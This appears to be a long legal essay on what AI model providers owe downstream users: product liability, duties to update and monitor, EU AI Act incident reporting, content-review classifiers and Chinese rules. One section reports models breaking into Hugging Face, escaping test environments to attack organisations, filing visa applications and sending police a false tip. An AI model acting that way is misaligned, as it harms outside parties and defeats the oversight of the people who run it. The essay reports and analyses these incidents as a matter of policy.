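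Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller volunteers to carry one out and does so negligently. The insurer Medmarc adds in *Post-Sale Duties* that a warning does not excuse a company for having sold a defective product. If a model update is the software equivalent of a recall, the Restatement does not oblige a provider to make one. But a provider that volunteers an update could be liable if it does so negligently, for example by releasing a fix for dosing errors that disables the model's warnings about allergies.

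The comparison with recalls may not hold well. Limits on recall make most sense for goods that are expensive to find and bring back because they are in the hands of thousands of owners. The provider of a hosted model has nothing to bring back, and it supplies the model afresh each time an application calls it. A court could therefore reasonably treat each answer given after a fault is discovered as a new supply of a product that the provider knows is dangerous. A seller's ordinary duties would then apply to each of those answers, and the narrow rule on recalls would hardly matter. The motor and golf-car cases do not settle this, because both concerned goods that had left the maker's premises.

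### The German duty to monitor products

German law requires more of a manufacturer after sale. Its courts have derived a duty to monitor products from section 823 of the Civil Code, the general rule that a person who carelessly injures someone else must pay for the damage. A manufacturer must collect and assess complaints, and must also look for signs of danger itself, for example in accident reports and technical literature. If it finds a serious danger, it must react, typically by warning users or changing later production. The duty also covers dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale.

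Under the American rule, a seller that does not know of a product's danger can be liable only if it "should know" of it. German law makes monitoring a separate duty, so a manufacturer that never set up a way to receive complaints is already at fault, although it pays only if that failure leads to an injury. The argument for updating leaves open how hard a provider should look for faults that nobody has reported. Under the German approach, the provider of a model that is popular in medical software could not simply wait for complaints. It might object that monitoring a medical adviser is the job of the developer, which is the adviser's manufacturer. That objection has some force when the developer's instructions or guideline library are to blame, but much less when the fault lies in the model.

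### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with strict liability, so an injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. It leaves claims based on fault, such as the German one, to national law. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of private data. A hospital that loses money because its medical adviser fails has no claim under it. A patient who suffers a privacy violation or discrimination also needs to rely on another law.

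Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. According to recital 13, this applies whether the software is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud. (Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no obligations.) The defendants in *Garcia* would therefore have had little success in Europe arguing that their app was a service.

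A provider could instead argue that a wrong dose is only information. The same recital says information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. The better answer is that the patient is complaining about a program that calculates badly, not about a written text, but no court has yet applied the Directive. A hosted model easily fits the word "software", but a bare file of weights is more debatable because the recital classes "mere source code" as information.

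The rules do not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. However, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

#### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. For software, this defence depends on "manufacturer's control", which Article 4(5) defines broadly. A manufacturer has control if it carries out or approves an update, a modification or the integration of a component. The ability to supply updates, directly or through a third party, is also enough. A provider that can deliver new versions to a cloud company therefore seems to have control, even if it never sees users' conversations.

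Control has three main effects under the Directive:

- A court takes into account when the product left the manufacturer's control, and not only when it first went on sale. A hosted model stays within the provider's control for as long as the provider can update it, so people may expect it to meet the standards of the day. The arrival of a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.
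- The manufacturer cannot plead that the defect arose later if it came from software, from an update or from the lack of an update necessary for safety.
- The manufacturer can plead that nobody could have discovered the defect, but only if this remained true throughout the period of control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the manufacturer happened to know. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

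The third effect could be harsh on providers. Once a university group publishes a method that exposes a fault, the provider probably loses the defence, even if nobody at the company has read the paper.

#### Component makers

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled its integration. A developer that chooses to build its medical adviser on a hosted model meets the second condition. If the model also made the adviser defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and national law decides how the two share the cost. If the provider is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

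Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. A provider would presumably argue that a developer's badly written prompt is part of the product's design. EU law is more lenient than the Restatement in one respect, because Article 8 requires the component to be defective. Under the Restatement, the maker of a sound component can also be liable for taking a substantial role in its integration.

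Contracts cannot limit what a company owes to an injured person, so the liability caps in providers' terms of service would not apply to a European patient's claim. The caps may still affect how the companies split the compensation between them. The Directive expressly allows a developer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a software supplier that is a small enterprise.

Most patients would be unable to prove a defect in a neural network, so the Directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. According to recital 48, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company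 can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

#### Missing updates

The rule on missing updates is the closest product liability law comes to a duty to update a model. If a product is unsafe because it lacks an update that the manufacturer could have supplied, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was safe at release. Under recital 51, however, the Directive does not impose "any obligation to provide updates or upgrades".

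Both can be true, because liability can make a provider pay for the results of an omission without forbidding it. A patient cannot use these rules to force a provider to correct its model, but the provider pays if the missing correction leads to an injury. A provider that finds corrections too expensive can withdraw the model instead. Liability may affect a careful company much as a duty would, but a company that expects few injured people to sue has less reason to act.

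There is some doubt about which updates count. The article covers any update "necessary to maintain safety". A provider could argue that this concerns hackers and not wrong doses, because Recital 51 is mostly about security vulnerabilities, but an article's wording should carry more weight than a recital's. The recital also exempts a manufacturer from liability when it cannot control installation, as when an owner ignores an update. Liability ends ten years after the product first went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

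### One fault under three laws

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer sells a hospital a medical adviser that runs on a hosted model. Two years later the provider updates the model, and the new version sometimes reads pounds as kilograms. A pharmacy that uses the same model reports the error, but someone at the provider files the report without investigating. Three weeks later, the parents of a 44-pound child ask the adviser how much of a drug to give. The correct dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams for a child of about 20 kilograms, but the adviser treats the weight as 44 kilograms and recommends 660 milligrams. After several days at that dose, the child has liver damage.

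In an American court, the parents would first have to show that a hosted model is a product. *Garcia* helps them, because their complaint concerns a flaw in the software, not an idea it expressed. They could then sue under section 5, because the component itself was defective. The provider could not rely much on the two years since the sale, because its own update introduced the error. The parents would also have a good claim for failure to warn, because the pharmacy's report gave the provider reason to know of the danger, the provider could have emailed every affected developer at little cost, and the developers could have switched the feature off. In Illinois, the failure-to-warn claim would probably fail. Under section 11, the provider would not be separately liable for not recalling the model, but that is no defence to the defect claim.

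A German claim based on the monitoring duty would focus on the three weeks. The parents would argue that a careful provider reads reports of dosing errors promptly, tests them, and then warns its customers or restores the earlier version. The provider did not investigate the report, so it could hardly argue that it needed the time to do so. If the pharmacy had never written, the parents would have a much harder case, because the court would have to decide whether the provider's own monitoring should have caught the error.

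Under the Directive, the parents would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They could sue the developer, the provider or both. The provider could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after release, because the defect came from an update within the provider's control. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the provider may have to pay all the compensation. The provider's best defence might be that it first offered the model in Europe before 9 December 2026, so the 1985 rules still apply. The parents would reply that the update was a substantial modification and so created a new product.

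The three laws diverge more if the model stays the same and medicine changes. Suppose the model never confused units, but in 2028 health authorities lowered the maximum dose of a drug and the model kept recommending the old one. In the United States the provider would have a strong position. The model was sound when sold, and section 11 requires no recall. The duty to warn would fail because it applies only if the people to be warned are unaware of the risk, and a developer of medical software can be expected to read new medical guidance at least as carefully as a general AI company does. A German court would probably look first to the developer for the same reason.

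The European rules leave more room for a claim, because the adviser lacks an update it needs to be safe. The developer would almost certainly be liable. The provider's liability depends on what the public may expect of a general-purpose model, as opposed to a product for patients. The provider could argue that the developer should have designed the adviser to keep up with dosing guidance, and needed only to add the new guideline to its library. That argument is good if the provider sold a general model with no medical promises, but poor if it advertised the model to hospitals as a source of current medical advice.

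## Monitoring downstream use and reporting incidents

In the example of the child's overdose, much depended on what the provider knew or should have known. A provider finds out about recurring faults through monitoring, which here means gathering evidence about how a model performs across all the applications built on it. Unlike content review, monitoring does not depend on examining individual exchanges.

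### Where the evidence comes from

Usage statistics are the easiest evidence to collect when the provider hosts the model. They can show how many requests each customer sends, which model version answered them, and how often it refused or failed to respond, but not whether an answer, such as a drug dose, was correct. They are mainly useful for judging other evidence against the volume of use, since two wrong doses in 1,000 consultations are a much worse sign than two in a million.

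Application developers send the most informative reports. A developer can send the question, its own instructions to the model, the wrong answer and the right one, which is usually enough for the provider to reproduce the fault. But developers only report a fault to the provider if they suspect the model. Complaints from patients are vaguer, because a patient often doesn't know which model the application uses, or even that the answer was wrong.

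Public incident databases collect reported cases of harm involving AI, mostly from the press. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three of them, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. These databases are slow; where the records gave both dates, the database's date for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began. They also depend on journalists, so an overdose known only to the family and the hospital would not appear.

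Each of these sources gives the provider less information as more companies stand between it and the user. Suppose the provider sells access to a software firm, which sells a medical adviser to a reseller, which supplies 40 hospitals. The provider sees only the software firm's account. A nurse who notices a wrong dose complains to the reseller, who may not know whose model the adviser uses. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a firm can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A firm usually knows the companies it has contracts with and little about anyone beyond them.

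Outsiders can't easily trace the parts of the supply chain that a provider can't see. Cen and colleagues mapped the chain from more than 13,000 public documents, and they warn that such documents leave out private deals. Coverage is also most detailed for the large model companies and gets sparser closer to patients. A provider could learn about more distant faults by contractually requiring each customer to pass on fault reports and to demand the same of its own customers. This fails wherever a firm in the chain ignores the clause.

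### Why rare faults need pooled reports

Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose once in every 50,000 consultations. Twenty developers have built medical advisers on it, and each adviser handles 5,000 consultations a month. Each developer can expect one case every ten months. Together the advisers handle 100,000 consultations a month, so a provider that receives every report can expect two cases a month.

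If the cases occur independently, a single developer has about a 30% chance of seeing none in a year and about a one-in-three chance of seeing two or more. One wrong dose in a year looks like a fluke or a typing error. The provider, with about 24 cases that year, would almost certainly notice the pattern.

In practice, most cases would go unreported. If staff notice and report one wrong dose in ten, the provider would hear of only one case every five months, but a single developer would wait more than eight years, on average, for its first report.

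Pooling also makes it easier to tell whether an update has made the model worse. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of dangerous doses. If every case is reported, the provider now expects four reports a month instead of two. The old version would have produced four or more reports in about one month in seven by chance, so a single bad month is weak evidence of a change. After six months, the provider would expect 24 reports instead of 12, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. A single developer would expect 1.2 cases instead of 0.6 over the same period, which is too few to detect the change.

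The pattern of reports also helps locate the fault. If they all come from one developer, the likely cause is that developer's instructions or guideline library, not the model.

The calculation overstates the benefit of pooling because it counts only the reports that matter. If each developer also forwards 50 complaints a month with other causes, the two real cases are among a thousand reports. Someone at the provider has to read and sort them. The employee who handled the pharmacy's report filed it without investigating. A standard form would help by recording the model version, the question, the model's answer and the correct answer. Most reports would not need a patient's name.

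Regulators could also pool incident reports. They already collect reports of vehicle crashes and of injuries from medical devices. A regulator has less reason than a provider to play down a fault, but it usually cannot rerun the question on the model to see what went wrong. It probably makes sense to send reports of serious injuries to both.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the European Union's main law on AI safety. It requires companies to document, monitor and report, whereas liability law mostly determines what a company should pay after someone is hurt. The Act divides these duties among the firms in the AI supply chain. A system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, or if it serves one of eight sensitive purposes, such as deciding access to education.

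| Who has the duty | What the firm must do | Who receives the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Document the model and keep the documents up to date | Developers that build on the model; authorities that ask | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also assess and reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025 |
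| Provider of a high-risk system, usually the application developer | Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | National authorities | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital | Watch how the system performs and report serious incidents | The system's provider and national authorities | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The documentation duty in the first row concerns downstream developers most directly. A Commission announcement republished in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that all providers of general-purpose models must document certain information and supply it to authorities or downstream firms. Under Article 53, the documents for developers must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. A provider that learned its model confuses pounds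 with kilograms but didn't update the documents would arguably breach that duty. The law firm Sidley points to a standard form that providers can use to record the information.

A model has "systemic risk" if its most advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The EU AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed guidance assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties for such models, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

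According to a guide by Standard Intelligence, a serious incident under Article 3(49) is one that directly or indirectly results in any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Liver damage from a dose that a medical adviser recommended would probably qualify as a serious incident, even though a parent gave the drug. The developer of a high-risk system must report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died and two in the gravest cases, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. The Commission has drafted guidance on these reports, but the law firm Freshfields notes that the draft covers only high-risk systems. The draft does not explain the separate duty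 of model providers.

The Act's most important gap for pooling is between the developer and the model provider. A hospital must report a serious incident to the developer, and the developer must report it to a national authority, but nothing in the Act expressly requires the developer to tell the company that trained the model. Article 25 requires a component supplier to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs, but this sends information from the supplier to the maker. All 20 developers in the pooling example could therefore comply fully with the Act without telling the model provider anything.

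Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticise the Act, arguing that rules which rely on disclosure by providers do not adequately address responsibility shared by many firms. They add that AI agents widen the gaps in knowledge between those firms. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so reports about one fault could reach a dozen national authorities before anyone at the AI Office saw the pattern.

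In 2026 an "omnibus" law amending the AI Act to simplify it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, which probably includes a medical adviser sold as a medical device. The dates for model providers' duties did not change. For at least a year, the Act requires the largest model companies to report serious incidents but does not yet require this of the developers and hospitals most likely to witness them.

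### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail for model providers is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow it or show in some other suitable way that they comply with the Act.

The part on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Its text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign it to assess risks continuously for as long as a model exists. This includes running quick, often automated tests at set points, for example after a certain time or when they give more users access, monitoring the model once it is on the market, and taking account of serious incidents. If any of this reveals a concern, they must deepen the assessment or repeat it in full,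 and they must address serious incidents as appropriate.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises Commitment 9 of the Code, which sets out how providers should learn of serious incidents. Providers must follow outside sources, including press reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report incidents. This reporting channel comes closest to supplying the link between developers and providers that the Act leaves out, though the Code cannot oblige developers to use it.

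The deadlines depend on how serious the incident is:

- The first report is due within 2 to 15 days. The law firm BCLP gives the limit as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Updates follow every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident.
- The final report is due within 60 days after that.

A report must set out the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. The provider of a hosted model often cannot establish the root cause alone. To find out why an adviser recommended 660 milligrams, the provider would need the developer's instructions and the passages the adviser retrieved from its library. The Code covers this problem in general terms, and its recitals recommend information-sharing agreements with licensees, firms that modify a model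 and firms that build on it.

Evidence also disappears quickly. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that the early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the provider learns of it. Under the Code, companies are therefore expected to keep records before any incident occurs. This can conflict with the short retention periods that customers with health data prefer, though a company could keep version numbers and error reports for years without keeping conversations.

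Companies also have a legal reason to prefer not to know about incidents, since a file of reports about wrong doses could help an injured patient sue. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, and a patient's lawyer could still ask for the file. In Germany, companies have less to gain from not knowing because they have a duty to monitor their products.

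The Code's monitoring is also unlikely to make providers search medical advisers and similar products for ordinary faults, such as dosing errors from confusing pounds with kilograms, before anyone is hurt. According to the Commission's announcement, the systemic-risk rules address risks including biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A provider would still have to report a death that its model helped to cause.

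### The first investigations

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on model providers. Its first cases concern reported attacks by models rather than faulty applications. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

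Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

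In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The hardest legal question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the Act applies to these incidents at all, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Stanciuc also reports the opposing view of people familiar with the matter, that a failure to assess risks during internal research could still fall under the Act. Resolving this will do little to clarify how closely a provider must watch its customers' applications, because neither incident involved one. Virkkunen's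 request about how companies monitor the use of their models is more relevant to that question, and a published decision on it would be the first official indication of how much monitoring is enough.

### How often companies report their own incidents

Companies seldom publicise particular failures without a duty to report them, at least in documents for investors. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this using filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements.

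The researchers collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risk warnings into the same 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information, and checked samples against a human's labels. They could compare the company's filings from before and after the incident in 1,901 cases.

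In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In another 44.5%, it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident. In only 5%, it first disclosed the risk after the incident. Companies reported the incident itself in just 33 cases, or 1.7%. The paper cites an earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla that found a similar figure, 1.3%.

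Some of the warnings for the half of incidents counted as disclosed are very general. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about a chatbot that made things up in long conversations. The share of incidents without a warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies revised their warnings to mention the technology, product or harm involved after only 23 of the 1,901 incidents. A hospital that read these filings would presumably learn little beyond what it already knew, that AI can make mistakes.

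Companies that only supplied the AI system were the most likely to have warned investors of a risk in advance (58%), followed by those that both supplied and deployed it (38%) and those that only deployed it (24%). The researchers suggest that deployers may rely instead on general warnings about defective products. This raises doubts about any scheme that relies on deployers to report faults, though deployers may still report faults to their suppliers even if they disclose little to investors.

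The 1.7% figure covers only one disclosure channel, which is written for investors, and the researchers stress that a missing disclosure does not show that a company broke the law. A single wrong answer from a chatbot is unlikely to matter to someone deciding whether to buy shares in Alphabet. A company might also have told its customers or a regulator, which the study would not have counted. The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries.

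The study also reveals little about foundation models inside other firms' products. Its main analysis links an incident to the company that provided or deployed the whole system, and leaves out whoever supplied a model within it. Adding those suppliers yielded only 53 more incidents, partly because some of the biggest suppliers are private. Another reason is probably that news reports about a faulty application rarely name the underlying model. When they don't, the model's provider could not find the incident by searching a database for its own name.

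### The White House demand

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act's reporting duties, but on 9 October 2026 the White House told AI companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials.

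Anthropic had told the State Department the day before that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. The Force's statement requires companies to disclose incidents immediately, remedy any harm and work with those affected to prevent a repeat. It describes this process as "not optional" and as a national security obligation.

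The statement has little legal force. It is not a statute or a signed executive order, and it sets no penalties. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but cites no legal provision that a court could enforce. It also doesn't define an incident. A model that files false visa applications clearly counts, but read literally, so does a medical adviser that recommends the wrong dose. If providers had to report every wrong answer in every application "immediately," they would send the government thousands of reports a day. The officials almost certainly had autonomous agents in mind.

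The visa applications also show that a deadline achieves little without monitoring. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and told the State Department within about two weeks. By then more than four months had passed since the first application and more than a month since the last. The European deadlines would not have shortened that delay, because they start only when a company learns of an incident.

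## Reviewing user inputs and model outputs

Incident reports reach a provider after something has gone wrong. Content review can catch a dangerous exchange while it is happening, or soon afterwards. The phrase covers four different duties, and a provider could owe one of them without owing the rest:

- blocking, in which software stops a request or an answer before it gets through
- flagging, in which software picks out an exchange for a person to read
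- accuracy checking, in which software or a person tests whether an answer is true
- acting on findings, for example by closing an account, warning the developer or calling the police

Suppose a patient asks a medical adviser how many paracetamol tablets would kill an adult. Blocking would replace the answer with a crisis line number. If the exchange were flagged instead, a reviewer would see it, perhaps the next morning, and someone would then have to decide whether to tell the hospital. An accuracy check would not help, because the correct answer is the dangerous one. In the case of the child's overdose, by contrast, nobody meant any harm, so a misuse filter would probably have let the answer through, and only a check of the arithmetic would have caught it.

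### How the methods work

Blocking and flagging mostly rely on classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. A classifier is often much smaller than the model it monitors. It gives each exchange a score, and the company chooses the score at which an exchange is blocked or flagged. A lower threshold catches more dangerous exchanges but also more harmless ones. Keyword lists are cheaper to run but less precise, since a word like "overdose" appears in most medicine leaflets. A classifier can check the request, the answer or both. Checking the answer helps because an attacker can disguise a question, but a useful answer usually has to contain the dangerous material.

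Account-level review looks for patterns across many exchanges. One question about rifles is unremarkable, but 40 in a week, mixed with questions about a school's timetable, are not. This review is harder in downstream applications because the provider's customer is the developer, so all the patients who use a medical advice app may appear to the provider as one account. The developer can attach the same scrambled ID to all of a patient's requests, which lets the provider see that they came from one person without learning who it was.

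A third method gives staff an overview without showing them conversations. A language model writes a short description of each exchange, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and staff see only groups large enough to hide any one person. A provider might learn, for example, that thousands of people ask its model to convert a child's weight, which would be a good reason to test that skill. The method can't find a lone attacker, because it hides small groups. A machine must still process every conversation, and the model that writes the descriptions may fail to leave out an identifying detail.

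Accuracy is harder to review because providers have no reference work for checking every answer on every subject. Narrow checks are much easier. For example, a few lines of code could recompute any weight-based dose, but the developer is better placed to write this check because they know which drugs and units the application uses.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous exchanges are rare, so even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10 million exchanges with a model are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would raise 99 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. The table compares this result with those of a more precise filter and of the same filter in a setting where dangerous exchanges are much more common.

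| Exchanges | Dangerous exchanges | Harmless exchanges wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 0.5% | 99 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 99 | about 50 | 67% |

The share of alarms that are true is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of exchanges that are dangerous, *s* is the share of those the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. When *p* is one in 100,000, as in the first two rows, *f* has to fall to about one in 100,000 before half the alarms are true. A high catch rate, such as the one Anthropic reported for its Fable 5 classifier, is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

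If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, the first filter creates about 1,670 hours of reading, close to a year's work for one person, and the second creates about 37 hours. A provider can cut the first workload to the second by running a slower, more accurate classifier on whatever the first filter flags. If that classifier keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, 94 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones remain, and the provider misses five more dangerous exchanges. In practice the result would probably be worse, since the two classifiers are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless conversations.

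The third row shows the value of context. The filter is no better than in the first row, but it screens a group in which one exchange in 100 is dangerous, such as new messages from accounts reviewers already had reason to worry about. This benefit is the main statistical argument for account-level review.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the provider must do with flagged exchanges. If the provider blocks all of them, the first filter wrongly blocks one request in 200. That might be tolerable if the errors were spread evenly, but they would cluster in applications where people legitimately discuss poisons, drugs and suicide, so the hospital would get far more than its share.

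### China's content duties

China has gone furthest in making content review a legal duty. In July 2023, its internet regulator and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. Article 9 holds providers of generative AI services legally responsible as producers of online content. Earlier Chinese rules had mostly treated online services as carriers of other people's material.

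Article 22 defines a provider broadly, including those who supply a service through a programming interface (Library of Congress, 2023). A company that sells access to its model can therefore be a provider alongside the developer whose chatbot displays the answer, and the Measures do little to divide the work between them. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a hospital tool that only staff use would fall outside them.

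Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, by warning them, restricting what they can do or ending their access. An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain the model, but the final text sets no such deadline.

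*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a national standard in force since November 2025, sets more detailed rules. According to the 2026 translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), providers must use keywords, classifiers or other means to screen what users type, and must suspend people who repeatedly enter unlawful or "unhealthy" material. The number of monitoring staff must match the size of the service. The reference methods in an appendix describe a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. If a model runs on the user's own device, the device must keep safety logs and be able to upload or export them, and the provider must send out patches for security flaws. These on-device rules are meant to preserve the visibility and control that a provider normally loses when its model runs on other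 people's computers.

The standard allows up to 10% of unfiltered sampled answers to contain one or more of 31 listed risks. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete and replace their models so quickly.

#### A false answer about a university

The Hangzhou Internet Court considered what a provider owes for content that is merely wrong. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus inaccurately. When the user objected, the chatbot replied that its description was correct, promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was not, and later suggested suing in the same court. The user sued there, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company that had trained the model and ran the chatbot.

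The court rejected the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), though some accounts date the decision to January. Neither side appealed. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. It also treated generative AI as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault, which a claimant under the new European directive does not have to do.

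The court then distinguished three duties. The provider has a strict duty to review content that the law prohibits. It must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong. Finally, it must take the technical measures that are usual in the industry, such as retrieval, to improve accuracy, but it doesn't have to guarantee the result. The court thought current technology could not check the truth of every answer to every possible question. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval, so it was not at fault, and the user had in any case shown no loss.

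In a commentary published with 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao describes the first duty as one of result and the third as one of means. On this reading, a provider is at fault whenever its model produces prohibited content, however hard it tried to prevent it. That seems too harsh for a single answer among millions, because no filter catches everything, and it is hard to reconcile with a standard that tolerates failures in a tenth of unfiltered samples.

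A wrong dose is inaccurate but not prohibited, so the parents of the child in the earlier example would have to show a lack of care. The court said that services in health care and psychological counselling must meet higher technical requirements, which would help the parents. It is unclear how much higher, and CTILS notes that the case does not settle what a provider owes when a false answer causes real injury.

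Chinese courts have been stricter with providers whose users misuse a service. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes another Hangzhou case, in which a platform let users create and share models that generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The platform had not made the pictures, but the court held it liable for contributing to copyright infringement because it had failed to take preventive measures, and an appeal court agreed. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports a case in which two AI service providers had to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan over mass-produced fake endorsements.

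### Whether a model provider is an intermediary

European law starts from nearly the opposite position. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, bars the EU and its member states from imposing any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The rule dates from a 2000 directive. Courts and authorities can still order a company to deal with a particular item, and a company can still review content voluntarily.

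The rule protects a model provider only if the provider is an intermediary. The Act recognises three kinds of intermediary: services that pass information along, services that store it temporarily to speed up its delivery, and services that host it at a user's request. All three handle information that comes from someone else. A saved history of a patient's questions fits the hosting category fairly well, but the answers don't, because the model composes them. A service that passes information along also loses its protection if it selects or alters that information, and generating an answer goes well beyond altering information.

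In 2026, two German courts held companies or their managers responsible for false statements generated by their AI systems. The first case concerned AI summaries on Google's search page that wrongly linked two publishers to scams. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that a Munich court held the summaries to be distinct content attributable to Google. The ruling is preliminary, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) notes that the injunction is temporary. In the second case, in Hamm, a chatbot on a beauty-treatment company's website falsely described the company's two doctors as specialists. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the court held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible for the chatbot's statements to consumers and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

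Neither court had to rule on a company whose model powers another firm's product. In Hamm, the firm that put the chatbot on its site was responsible, whatever data had gone into the model. A hospital or developer will therefore find it hard to shift responsibility to the model's provider by calling the answers someone else's. Even so, the better view is that the provider is not an intermediary for outputs, so the ban would not prevent a law requiring it to review them.

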